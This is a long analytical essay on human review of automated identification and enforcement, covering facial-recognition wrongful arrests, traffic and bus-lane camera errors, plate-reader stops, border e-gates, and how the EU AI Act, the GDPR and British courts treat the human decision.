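Another arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office followed a correct face match. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes the case, relying on a report by the news site Florida Trib. A known sex offender used a dating app to contact an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He sent her two photographs copied from the Facebook page of a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager.

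The police ran the photographs through a Florida database of about 15 million custody pictures and 25 million driving licence pictures, and arrested the man it returned as a candidate. He was the assistant manager, and the photographs did show him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant.

The match was correct, so even expert reviewers could all have accepted it. The police went wrong afterward, when they assumed that the man in the photographs had sent them. They could have tested that by finding out who controlled the account. The same question arises whenever a suspect supplies the picture. In Richardson's case, the car seller had handed over a fake Georgia identity card. Biometric Update notes that it is unclear whose face was on the card, although the sheriff's office says its search used the surveillance footage.

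### What inspectors found in British forces

The British evidence includes an inspection as well as individual cases. In November 2025 the Home Secretary asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use investigative searches. In March and April 2026 its inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces (British Transport Police, the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey), and HMICFRS published its report that November. The inspectors did not visit Thames Valley, the force that arrested Choudhury.

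According to inspection findings quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often understood the technology's limits less well. Some did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further inquiries before acting on it. In a small number of cases, the inspectors found, officers had relied too heavily on the technology and taken inappropriate action as a result. These few cases from seven forces are not enough to estimate a national rate, particularly because the forces kept poor records.

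HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate's announcement of the report, adds that investigators did not always receive the training they needed. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, most guidance and training is for the operators who run the searches. Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search. So the people who decide what to do with a match tend to have had less training than the people who produce it.

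The operators are not always well prepared either. Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of them thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users answered, which implies that about 6,000 people were eligible. If those who answered were unusually interested in the subject, eligible users as a whole know less than the results suggest. They could also know more, if people with complaints about their training were more likely to respond.

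Each force is supposed to check a sample of at least 1% of its own search records. The inspectors cite figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council on what the 43 forces in England and Wales did.

| Result of the internal audit | Forces |
|---|---|
| Examined more records than required | 10 |
| Examined the required number | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
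| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces, just over a quarter, could show that they had done at least the minimum. Another 22 could not, though some of them may have carried out an audit and failed to report it properly. The other nine had either no auditor or one who could not see the records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, audited five police forces and found weaker compliance for investigative searches than for live recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. It gave Greater Manchester Police only a "limited" rating for the searches because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who did what. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* (2025) reports that the force ran 5,290 searches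 on that database in 2023–24.

The inspection also shows how much the police chose to leave to human review. After the National Physical Laboratory found in 2024 that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some groups, police leaders raised the match threshold. They told chief constables about the change in November 2024, but lowered the threshold again later that month after users complained. The lower threshold gave investigators more leads but also more false matches to catch, and some of them did not know at the time that a match needed checking.

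HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. In its response to the report, Big Brother Watch cites the earlier wrongful arrests of Choudhury and a roofer in Harlesden, evidently Colin McMahon. Citing McMahon's case in this response is consistent with the explanation that an investigative search, not the live camera, first linked him to the theft.

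### Fifteen known cases and no error rate

The ACLU has counted 15 wrongful arrests across the United States, including those of Lipps, Richardson and Dillon. This count is best read as a minimum, because cases can take years to become public and some people may never learn that a search led the police to them. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin was also arrested in 2021, in St Louis, and his case became public more than three years later. The count can therefore rise without any new wrongful arrests.

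Other cases are hard to classify. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale. He has always said the match was false, and the ACLU says he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it. The supermarket manager was innocent, but his match was correct, so he would not appear on a list of false matches.

The most useful error rate would be the share of people arrested after a match who turned out to be innocent. Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not be enough to calculate it without the total number of arrests that followed a match, which the ACLU's count does not include. Dividing 15 by the number of searches would make the risk to a person the software picks out look far too small, because most searches probably lead to no arrest.

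Britain could come closer to measuring it by following a random sample of matches through to the end of each case, since its police forces share the national database. The inspectors say forces often lack the management information to show what their searches contributed.

### What police gain from the searches

The searches can save a lot of time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifying someone typically took minutes with a search and about fourteen days without one. The force used the technology on CCTV images, including some from a bus, to find Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence in 2021.

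A later version of the Home Office factsheet describes Phillip Thompson, who admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him. His case also shows a sound way to use a match, because the conviction rested on his guilty plea rather than the resemblance.

HMICFRS calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them properly. It says they also benefit privacy, because a force that can search a database has less need to publish a suspect's picture and ask the public for a name. Public appeals have a similar weakness to face searches, since people who recognise someone in a blurred picture may also be naming a lookalike.

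These successes don't show how often a search helps, just as the ACLU's list doesn't show how often one does harm. The inspectors found that forces generally could not show any improvement in performance. In Scotland, the Biometrics Commissioner's review found that about 98% of police searches in 2023–24 produced no lead. That is not necessarily a failure, because a search takes little effort and many offenders are not in the database. But only the small minority of searches that produce a lead are useful to police, and those same searches can also get an innocent person arrested.

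Checking those few leads properly need not cancel the gain in speed. On the South Wales figures, a force that spent a week checking timesheets, bank records and the suspect's own account would still finish in about half the time an identification used to take.

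## What happens when nobody reviews the match before action is taken?

Traffic cameras flag thousands of vehicles a day, so authorities can't spend a week on each case. Many still have someone look at the picture before a fine goes out, but that person may look only very briefly or check only part of what makes the driver liable. Some systems that send police to a car, a shop or a school have the same weakness, and the consequences come sooner.

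### How a photograph becomes a fine

A speed camera measures a vehicle's speed and photographs the vehicle if it is over the limit. Software reads the number plate, and the authority looks up the registered keeper and posts a notice. A bus-lane camera works in much the same way, except that it records where the vehicle was and when. A fine can be wrong even if the software reads the plate correctly, because the fine also depends on a speed, a limit, a place or a time, and the photograph may not show whether those are right.

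Images from cameras that detect drivers holding phones need more interpretation, since the software has to identify what is in someone's hand. Queensland, Australia, has a large programme of these cameras, which also detect unfastened seat belts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024.

| Stage | Cases | Share that went on to the next stage |
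|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the photographs | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| The contractor's staff check what the software flagged | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Two people at the state revenue office check what the contractor passed on | 137,000 | 83% |
| The state issues a fine | 114,000 | |

Human reviewers rejected about 96% of the software's flags. If the state had sent a fine for every flag, it would have issued about 24 fines for each one its officials approved.

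That rate is poor for an automatic system, but the software only has to discard photographs unlikely to show an offence. The audit office explains that the large number of reviews lets staff check more of the software's judgments while its accuracy improves. An authority that removed the reviewers would presumably make the software stricter and accept more missed offences.

In the second check, the revenue office dropped about 23,000 cases, or one in six of those the contractor's staff had already accepted. Some of these may have been genuine offences with an unclear picture or an exempt driver, so they were not necessarily mistakes by the first reviewers.

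Queensland's first reviewers, who work for a contractor, reject 19 out of 20 cases, whereas a police reviewer in London may go months without seeing a false alert. Experiments on face matching suggest that people miss whatever is rare. If so, the contractor's staff are more likely to let a guilty driver off than to pass an innocent one on to the next stage.

The workload is also manageable. Checking 2.7 million cases a year at ten seconds each takes 7,500 hours, the work of four or five full-time staff. That seems a small effort given that the penalty for using a phone rose to A$1,209 and four demerit points in July 2025, according to CarExpert.

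The figures don't show how many wrong fines got past all of these people, because the 114,000 include fines that the state later withdrew. They also don't show how many offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it discarded. The transport department audits the software weekly by comparing its results with human assessments, but these audits would reveal missed offences only if they included discarded photographs.

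The Queensland Audit Office also found that the department had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024. However, it credited the department with controls that support accuracy and fairness, including the human review.

### The bus-lane tickets that reviewers missed

New York's transit agency, the MTA, puts cameras on buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes and bus stops. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports two batches of wrongly issued tickets. About 800 came from what the MTA called a programming error by its supplier, Hayden AI. About 3,000 more went out during a 60-day period when drivers were supposed to get only warnings.

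NBC New York reports that the city's automated cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 violations a day, and that the city's transportation department says a human reviews every one. The department would not say how many people do this work or how they missed hundreds of wrong tickets on two bus routes. At 30 seconds per violation, the reviews would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. If the department has far fewer, reviewers can't do much more than glance at each violation.

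But more staff would not have fixed both errors. A picture taken during the warning period may have shown a car that really was blocking a bus lane, with only the date making the ticket wrong, so a reviewer would have needed to know when enforcement began on that route. The programming error should have been easier to catch in at least some cases, since one driver told NBC New York that the car was not in the bus lane at all. A reviewer might have noticed this by comparing the picture with the position of the lane, but not by checking only that the software had read the plate correctly.

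Appeals were the next safeguard, and they did not work well either. A driver named Han fought his tickets in court with little success, then took the story to local television. Letters of apology followed. The MTA says it has reversed all 3,800 violations and is refunding any payments.

Errors of this kind can affect the same person repeatedly, because a wrongly configured camera will flag a car each time its owner parks in the same legal spot. The fines also increase, from $50 for a first offence to $250 for a fifth within 12 months on the scale in the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*, so five wrong tickets would cost a driver $750.

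### Speed cameras that lagged behind the signs

On some English motorways and A-roads, electronic signs change the speed limit according to traffic, and cameras enforce the displayed limit. After an upgrade that began in 2019, some cameras sometimes lagged behind the signs. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives the example of a driver doing 40 miles per hour under a limit of 40. The sign changes to 50 and the driver speeds up, but the camera still enforces 40.

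Lightwood's ministerial statement to Parliament in December 2025, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, reported about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly six million on the affected cameras. Not all of the wrong activations led to a penalty. The error rate was about one in 2,300, compared with one in 200 for London's face recognition alerts, but there were still thousands of errors because the cameras activated so often.

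After police wrongly sent a driver a notice of prosecution, the driver's dashcam footage exposed a mismatch between the signs and the cameras. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) describes the independent review that followed, led by Tracy Westall. Westall writes that the problem could have gone undetected without the footage.

The police decide whether to act on these activations, so the system did allow for human judgment. But they rely on National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the roads, for accurate data. A reviewer given a photograph of a car, its measured speed and the wrong limit would see no sign of the error.

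Avon and Somerset Police told National Highways about the case on 25 January 2025. Almost nine months later, on 17 October, the company stopped its supplier from sending the police data from the variable speed cameras. At the average rate since 2021, about 400 more wrong activations would have occurred during that time. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reports that Westall's review found ten missed opportunities to respond sooner.

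Refunding the fines and removing the penalty points was simpler than dealing with the other consequences. Police leaders also told the forces involved to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. According to Irwin Mitchell, over 36,000 speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of points, were cancelled. That is about 14 courses for every wrong activation, and most of those drivers had presumably been speeding. Some losses are harder to trace than a fine. In January 2026, the local radio station Vibe 107.6 carried a report that drivers who could prove other costs, such as higher insurance premiums, might be able to claim compensation.

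National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced a data check to stop further wrong prosecutions. A computerised check of this kind can compare the time of every activation with the record of what the sign was showing, which a reviewer can't do.

Tests after the review found a second possible fault. National Highways estimated from modelling that the circumstances behind it had a probability of no more than 0.1%, and the government said there was no evidence that it had affected any driver. In November 2026 the Home Office nevertheless revoked the cameras' type approval, the official assurance that a device is accurate and that courts can rely on its evidence. This put all 154 affected cameras out of use.

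Ministers said they would not accept even a "hypothetical risk" of wrongful prosecution. No police officer with a speed gun could meet that standard, but it is easier to understand when a camera's record serves as proof of the offence, because a driver without a dashcam has little evidence to challenge it.

### Number plates and drawn guns

When a number-plate reader flags a car as stolen, police in the United States often treat it as dangerous and approach with guns drawn.

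In San Francisco in 2009, a camera on a patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate. The picture was too dark to read. An officer radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who replied that it belonged to a stolen grey truck. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. A sergeant further along the road was close enough to read her plate, but he stopped her without doing so because he assumed the first officer had checked it. Officers pointed guns at her, handcuffed her and made her kneel.

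The dispatcher confirmed only that the misread number was on the list. The officers treated that answer as a check on the reading, but it repeated the same error, as a line-up built around a face match can. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a lower court's ruling for the police and held that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful.

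Even a correctly read plate can lead police to the wrong car. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was out with four girls from her family, the youngest aged six. Officers drew their guns, had the girls lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. Her plate had the same number as a stolen vehicle's, but that vehicle was a motorcycle registered in Montana, and she was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. Gilliam's own car had been stolen and recovered earlier that year, which police said might have added to the confusion. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million.

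In both cases, an officer could have seen the mistake by looking at the vehicle. A mistake is harder to spot when the camera reads the plate correctly but the record is out of date, for instance because nobody removed a recovered car from the stolen list. The plate, state and model then all match the alert, so the officer has to ask the force that made the entry whether it is still valid.

In another Colorado case, in September 2025, a police sergeant accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel and gave her a court summons, partly because plate cameras had recorded her vehicle in the area. The case did not involve a stolen-car list or an armed stop. The cameras had read her plate correctly, but driving through the neighbourhood did not make her the thief. Like the English driver with the dashcam, she had a recording. She put together her own evidence, including footage from her vehicle's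 cameras, and the police withdrew the summons.

Under the break-even formula used earlier for faces, the case for reviewing plate alerts is much stronger. Suppose an officer with a clear view accepts 99% of correct reads and only 1% of wrong ones. Review then reduces total errors whenever more than about 1% of alerts are wrong. For the volunteers who compared faces, that threshold was 29%. If a wrongful stop at gunpoint is ten times worse than a missed stolen car, review is worthwhile even when only one alert in 1,000 is wrong. Checking the plate takes a few seconds, and the officer is usually already behind the car.

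### Alerts that go straight to responders

Some systems have no reviewer and send alerts directly to the people who will act on them. In New Orleans, a private non-profit, Project NOLA, ran live recognition on its own camera network and sent alerts to police officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance had restricted police use of face recognition to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes, and trained examiners at a state centre were to check the results. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the alerts had bypassed these rules for about two years. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April 2025.

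Officers in New Orleans could still compare the two pictures on their phones before stopping anyone. But that left the judgment to whichever officer was nearest, as had happened with the handheld devices in Romford.

Facewatch, a British company that supplies live facial recognition to shops, plans to call the police itself. Its new platform will do so when one of "the most serious offenders" sets off a match on entering a participating shop, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Its chief executive says the system delivers alerts within four seconds, down from nine in January 2026. Facewatch will first test the police calls with retailers that already use its system.

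Facewatch claims an accuracy of 99.98%, which it attributes to two algorithms and human review. If that means 99.98% of alerts are correct, about 60 of the nearly 300,000 alerts it sent customers in the first half of 2026 were wrong. If it means 99.98% of scanned faces are handled correctly, there could be up to 200 wrong alerts for every million shoppers.

The human review is also hard to reconcile with how quickly the call is made. A Facewatch reviewer who checks the match before the call has less than four seconds to do it. Volunteers in the online experiments took four to six seconds over each pair of faces and still made many mistakes. If the reviewer checks the match after the call, the police may be on their way before anyone has looked.

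Charlie Whelton of Liberty, a civil-liberties organisation, raises a different objection that applies even if every match is correct. It is not illegal to walk into a shop, even for someone staff have caught stealing before. A match may be good grounds for a guard to keep watch, but it doesn't give the police an offence to deal with when they arrive, unless a court order bans the person from the shop. The plan makes more sense for someone who has attacked staff, because calling for help early may prevent an injury, and a worker facing that person may not be able to reach a phone.

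Even when a reviewer correctly rejects an alert, the response may still go ahead. At a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, software that looks for guns in camera footage flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old carrying an empty bag of crisps as he waited outside after football practice. The system detects objects, not faces, but its alerts follow a similar path. The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him.

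The safety staff judged the picture correctly within minutes. Their decision had no effect because the alert had reached the principal before they finished the review, and the cancellation did not reach the principal in time. Sending an alert to several people at once is fast, but any of them can start a response, and cancelling the alert depends on reaching them all.

### What automation does better

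In each of these failures, somebody missed an error or never looked for one. Adding a reviewer might help, but it also creates problems. Reviewers reject some correct matches, as the volunteers did with a third of the hardest true pairs. They are slower than software, which matters if a violent person is coming through the door. They also differ from one another, and the same person may be stricter in the morning than in the afternoon.

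A speed camera applies the same limit to every car that passes, regardless of who is driving. An officer at the roadside can stop only a few speeding drivers and has to choose among them, which leaves room for prejudice or favouritism. This argument for automated enforcement is weaker for face recognition, because some algorithms make more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. It also doesn't apply to where the cameras are placed, because people still decide that.

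Software faults can also be easier to put right. Once National Highways understood the fault, it could use its data to count the wrong activations and give the police the information they needed to contact the drivers. No such record exists of the drivers whom officers wrongly stopped by the roadside over the same years. But someone has to discover the fault first, and in both England and New York that took a persistent driver.

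If each check cost £1, finding each wrong activation on the affected English cameras would have cost about £2,300, even if reviewers never missed one. The usual fixed penalty for speeding is £100. Reviewers could not have seen the fault in a photograph, so the money would have been wasted. In Queensland, 19 in 20 flags fail the first check, so almost every check at that stage stops a case that should not become a fine.

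How strong the case for automation is depends mainly on how severe the resulting action is, whether someone can undo it, and whether what the camera recorded is enough to establish the offence.

| Action | Severity | Can it be undone? | Does the recorded fact settle the offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bus-lane ticket | $50, rising to $250 | Yes, by a refund | Usually, if the lane and the dates are set correctly |
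| English speeding penalty | A fine and points | Mostly, though not the time or every added cost | Yes, if the camera has the right limit |
| Queensland phone fine | A$1,209 and four points | Mostly | Often not, because someone has to interpret the picture |
| Police called to a shop | A public confrontation, possibly a search | Only in part | No, because entering a shop is not an offence |
| Armed stop of a car | Risk of injury or death | No | No, because the plate doesn't show who is driving or whether the record is current |

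The New York ticket is the best candidate for automation in the table, despite what went wrong there. The penalty is small, the agency can refund it in full, and a vehicle was either in the lane or not. It mainly needed a test of the settings before the first ticket went out, which the MTA says is normally the purpose of the warning period. An appeal would also have to cover those settings, or it will keep producing the same wrong result.

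English speeding penalties come close to this, but points can add up until a driver loses their licence, and a refund doesn't compensate someone who lost a job as a result. So a fault that repeatedly penalises the same commuter can do more harm than the severity of a single penalty suggests.

Queensland's phone fines lack the third feature, because a dark object in a driver's hand may be a phone or a wallet, and human reviewers reject most of the software's suggestions. Armed stops lack all three. The need for speed doesn't justify skipping review in those stops either, because the officer can read the plate while following the car.

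### Border gates that can say yes but not no

An airport e-gate can admit a traveller by itself, but only a person can refuse entry. The gate opens if the traveller's face matches the passport photograph and the other border checks raise no concern. If the match fails, the gate stays closed and the traveller goes to an officer.

The gate easily passes the test for an honest traveller. If it wrongly rejects them, they wait a few minutes in a queue and the officer can correct the mistake on the spot. The serious error is letting through someone who is using another person's passport, because no officer sees that traveller and there may be no second chance to check.

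Some invented rates show how the two checks combine. Suppose 100,000 travellers, ten of them impostors, use gates that wrongly stop 3% of honest travellers and stop 90% of impostors. Officers then see about 3,000 honest people and nine impostors. If they recognise 80% of these impostors, they catch about seven. The other three enter the country, one through the gate and two past an officer.

| Design | Honest travellers whom officers must check | Honest travellers refused by a machine | Impostors caught |
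|---|---|---|---|
| Officers check everyone | 99,990 | 0 | 8 |
| Gates admit, officers decide the rest | about 3,000 | 0 | about 7 |
| Gates admit and refuse | 0 | about 3,000 | 9 |

The fully automatic design catches the most impostors, because no officer can overrule a correct refusal. It also turns away 3,000 people with valid passports, which no border agency could defend. The mixed design catches almost as many impostors as having officers check everyone, with about 3% of the work.

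The officers in that design have the same difficulty with rare errors as London's reviewers, because only about one in 330 of the people sent to them is an impostor. The rest failed to match for ordinary reasons, such as a new beard or an old photograph.

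## What does the law require of the human decision?

A border officer who refuses a traveller has at least looked at the passport and spoken to the person holding it. Laws on recognition cameras also call for a human decision, but they vary in how much that person has to do. Most of their rules are of three kinds:

- A participation rule requires a person to take part in the decision.
- A judgment rule requires that person to be able to judge independently, which takes training, information and the authority to reject a match.
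- An evidence rule stops the police from acting on a match alone, however carefully someone reviewed it.

A trained reviewer with the authority to reject any alert could approve every one within two seconds and still satisfy a rule that only requires human participation. The results may also look excellent. Holgate and Farbey record that London's cameras sent 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of 2024, none of them false, so someone who approved them all without looking would have made no mistakes. The law therefore needs some way to treat this kind of review as inadequate before a mistake happens, or to protect the person flagged when one does.

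### Live cameras under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to authorise it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours.

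Article 5(3) of the Act also bars police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a live system. An arrest clearly has such an effect, but it is less clear that a short conversation in the street does. Under Western Australia's broader police policy, as Eurasia Review describes it, a live alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use any other police power.

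Whether the two-second reviewer breaks Article 5(3) depends on the word "solely", which the Act doesn't define. The police could argue that a decision no longer rests solely on the machine once a person has approved it. The better reading is probably that the decision still rests solely on the match if the approval adds no information, because otherwise a single click would be enough to avoid the rule.

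If an officer then stops the person and finds that their name matches the one on the watchlist, an arrest would have a second basis, and the careless approval would matter much less. So Article 5(3) gives more protection against a wrongful arrest than against a wrongful stop.

### Two people must confirm the match

Article 14(5) goes further by barring anyone from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers live recognition and investigative searches, but not passport e-gates, which only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

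This requirement combines a participation rule with a judgment rule, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or require reviewers to give reasons. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. It also suggests that an automatic record of the separate checks could be sufficient, and two reviewers could produce that record by each clicking "confirm" after two seconds.

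Other parts of the Act make this harder to defend. These systems are classed as high-risk, so Article 14(4) requires suppliers to provide them in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to choose competent people for this oversight and support them. A police force would arguably break that duty if it gave reviewers so many alerts that they had only two seconds for each. The case against the force would be weaker if reviewers had plenty of time and chose not to use it.

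The requirement for two people also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The main users of these systems could therefore be exempt. Private companies could not use the exception, and a supplier that promised shops an alert within four seconds, as Facewatch does in Britain, would struggle to fit in two separate checks.

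There is a reasonable case for some exception, because a wanted person may walk away during a second check. That argument is much weaker for investigative searches, where the police usually have days, but the exception doesn't distinguish them from urgent ones.

### Later searches and the delayed dates

Article 26(10) requires police who run an investigative search for a particular suspect or convicted person to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect if it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

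Most of the wrongful arrests described earlier began with this sort of initial identification. Police in an EU country probably wouldn't need authorisation to run footage of a bank fraud through a database for an initial identification, as police did in the Lipps case. But the same article bans police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the result, and that ban has no exception for initial identifications.

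This evidence rule would stop an arrest based only on the match and a two-second review. It is less clear whether the rule would still stop the arrest if a witness then picked the suspect from a line-up. The decision would literally no longer rest solely on the software's output, even though the witness was shown the suspect's photograph because of the software's match.

The civil-liberties organisation Statewatch advises Britain not to copy the EU's law. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* describes the safeguards as "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The law's failure to define "solely" supports the criticism that they are vague, and the exception to the two-person rule supports the criticism that they can be circumvented.

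Some of these rules are not yet binding. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect that July and postponed them.

| Article of the AI Act | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3) | No adverse legal decision based solely on a live match | 2 February 2025 |
| 14(5) | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
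| 26(10) | Authorisation for some later searches, and no adverse legal decision based solely on the result | 2 December 2027 |

The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems that were already in use when the duties began. Police may therefore have more time than the table shows to adapt their older systems.

### When the score is already the decision

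Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes a shop's automated decision to bar a customer, for example, if the ban affects the customer significantly enough. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but these are narrower when the decision uses biometric data.

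A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police work. Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. This exception could permit an automatic traffic fine that an official reviews only if the driver objects.

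Both articles mainly require a human to take part in the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it clearer how much participation they require when it ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision.

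The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender that formally made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not formally have decided anything.

The reasoning fits the two-second reviewer well. If approval always follows the match, the software has arguably already made the decision. A company that sends alerts to shops could be in a similar position to SCHUFA if shop staff nearly always follow the alerts. The comparison is not exact, because a credit score predicts someone's behaviour, whereas a face match suggests who they are. The court was also interpreting the GDPR, and did not apply the similarly worded Law Enforcement Directive to police.

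It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the system. If 99.5% of alerts are correct, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of over-reliance. A court would want to know what the reviewer looked at and whether they ever rejected a match.

European data protection authorities adopted guidance in 2018 that courts can use to assess human review. It requires human oversight to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The reviewer in the example has the authority but cannot have considered much data in two seconds.

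### What the British courts have decided

The first important British judgment, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, directly addressed the value of a human check. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live recognition and won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020. As Ball recounts, one was that the interference with his privacy was not in accordance with the law, and another was that the police had not done enough to guard against racial or gender bias.

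On privacy, the court found that the force's policies left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required". On bias, the court considered whether the force had met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. South Wales Police pointed out that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not satisfy the duty, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers.

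Under *Bridges*, a police force can't use human review as a reason not to find out whether its software is biased, even if its reviewers spend two minutes on each match instead of two seconds.

Bridges lost on proportionality, the test of whether a measure's benefit justifies its effect on people's rights. The court considered the effect on him negligible because he was not on the watchlist and the police had not stopped him. It added that scanning many other people in the same position did not give that effect more weight.

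Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second case. Officers had wrongly stopped Thompson after the cameras confused him with his brother. After the two challenged the Metropolitan Police's old policy, the force reviewed it and introduced a new one in September 2024. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, the new policy removed broad watchlist categories such as victims and associates of other people on the list. The claimants then challenged the new policy, and the High Court ruled against them in April 2026.

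The claimants argued that the policy gave individual officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The legal test was whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, meaning those based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". The judges found that it did not. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy limits deployments to three purposes, sets detailed criteria for the watchlist and the location, and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

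One of those purposes is policing crime hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and can treat one as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local area. An expert for the claimants first calculated that the rules allowed cameras in 85% of the force's area, and later gave 62% after counting only roads and paths. The force put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6%. Holgate and Farbey found the expert's figures unhelpful, because a policy can cover a large area and still set clear limits on how officers choose.

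The claimants also objected that the force could use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The court accepted that the phrase meant the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge and that it did not allow an officer to act on a hunch.

### What the 2026 case left open

The court's ruling on discretion mostly concerns what officers do before the cameras start. The court also quoted the policy's rules for what happens after an alert, including that "It must not be an automatic consequence that an Alert results in an Engagement". Engagement officers must also consider what might have caused the software to make a false match. An officer who approved every match in two seconds would almost certainly breach these rules.

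But evidence of such a reviewer would probably not have changed the result, because the judges were deciding whether the written policy was lawful and treated complaints about how officers applied it as irrelevant. The claimants suggested that the police had used the same watchlist at two locations. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a law firm's account of the case, the court declined to reach a conclusion because the claimants had not properly pleaded the point. Someone who wanted to challenge careless reviews would need to bring a different claim.

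Several other questions were outside the case. The claimants did not ask whether the force's use of the cameras was proportionate or whether the force had met the equality duty. Nobody suggested that the policy broke data protection law. The judges refused to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, because that would have required speculation about the future. William Page, a legal academic writing for the law blog Inforrm, calls the failure to press the equality point a missed opportunity. The Court of Appeal had found in 2020 that human review was not enough to meet the equality duty.

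The judges heard arguments about discrimination but were not persuaded that it made the policy unlawful. CMS reads the judgment as leaving room for a challenge with better evidence. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups described earlier could be relevant to such a case. However, the court heard unchallenged evidence that a 2023 test of the London software had found no statistically significant differences between these groups.

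On the day of the judgment, Thompson decided to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*. He needs permission to appeal, and the High Court's ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it. The judgment records that officers ended his stop after considering police records about his brother, so information from outside the two photographs seems to have helped where the first review had not.

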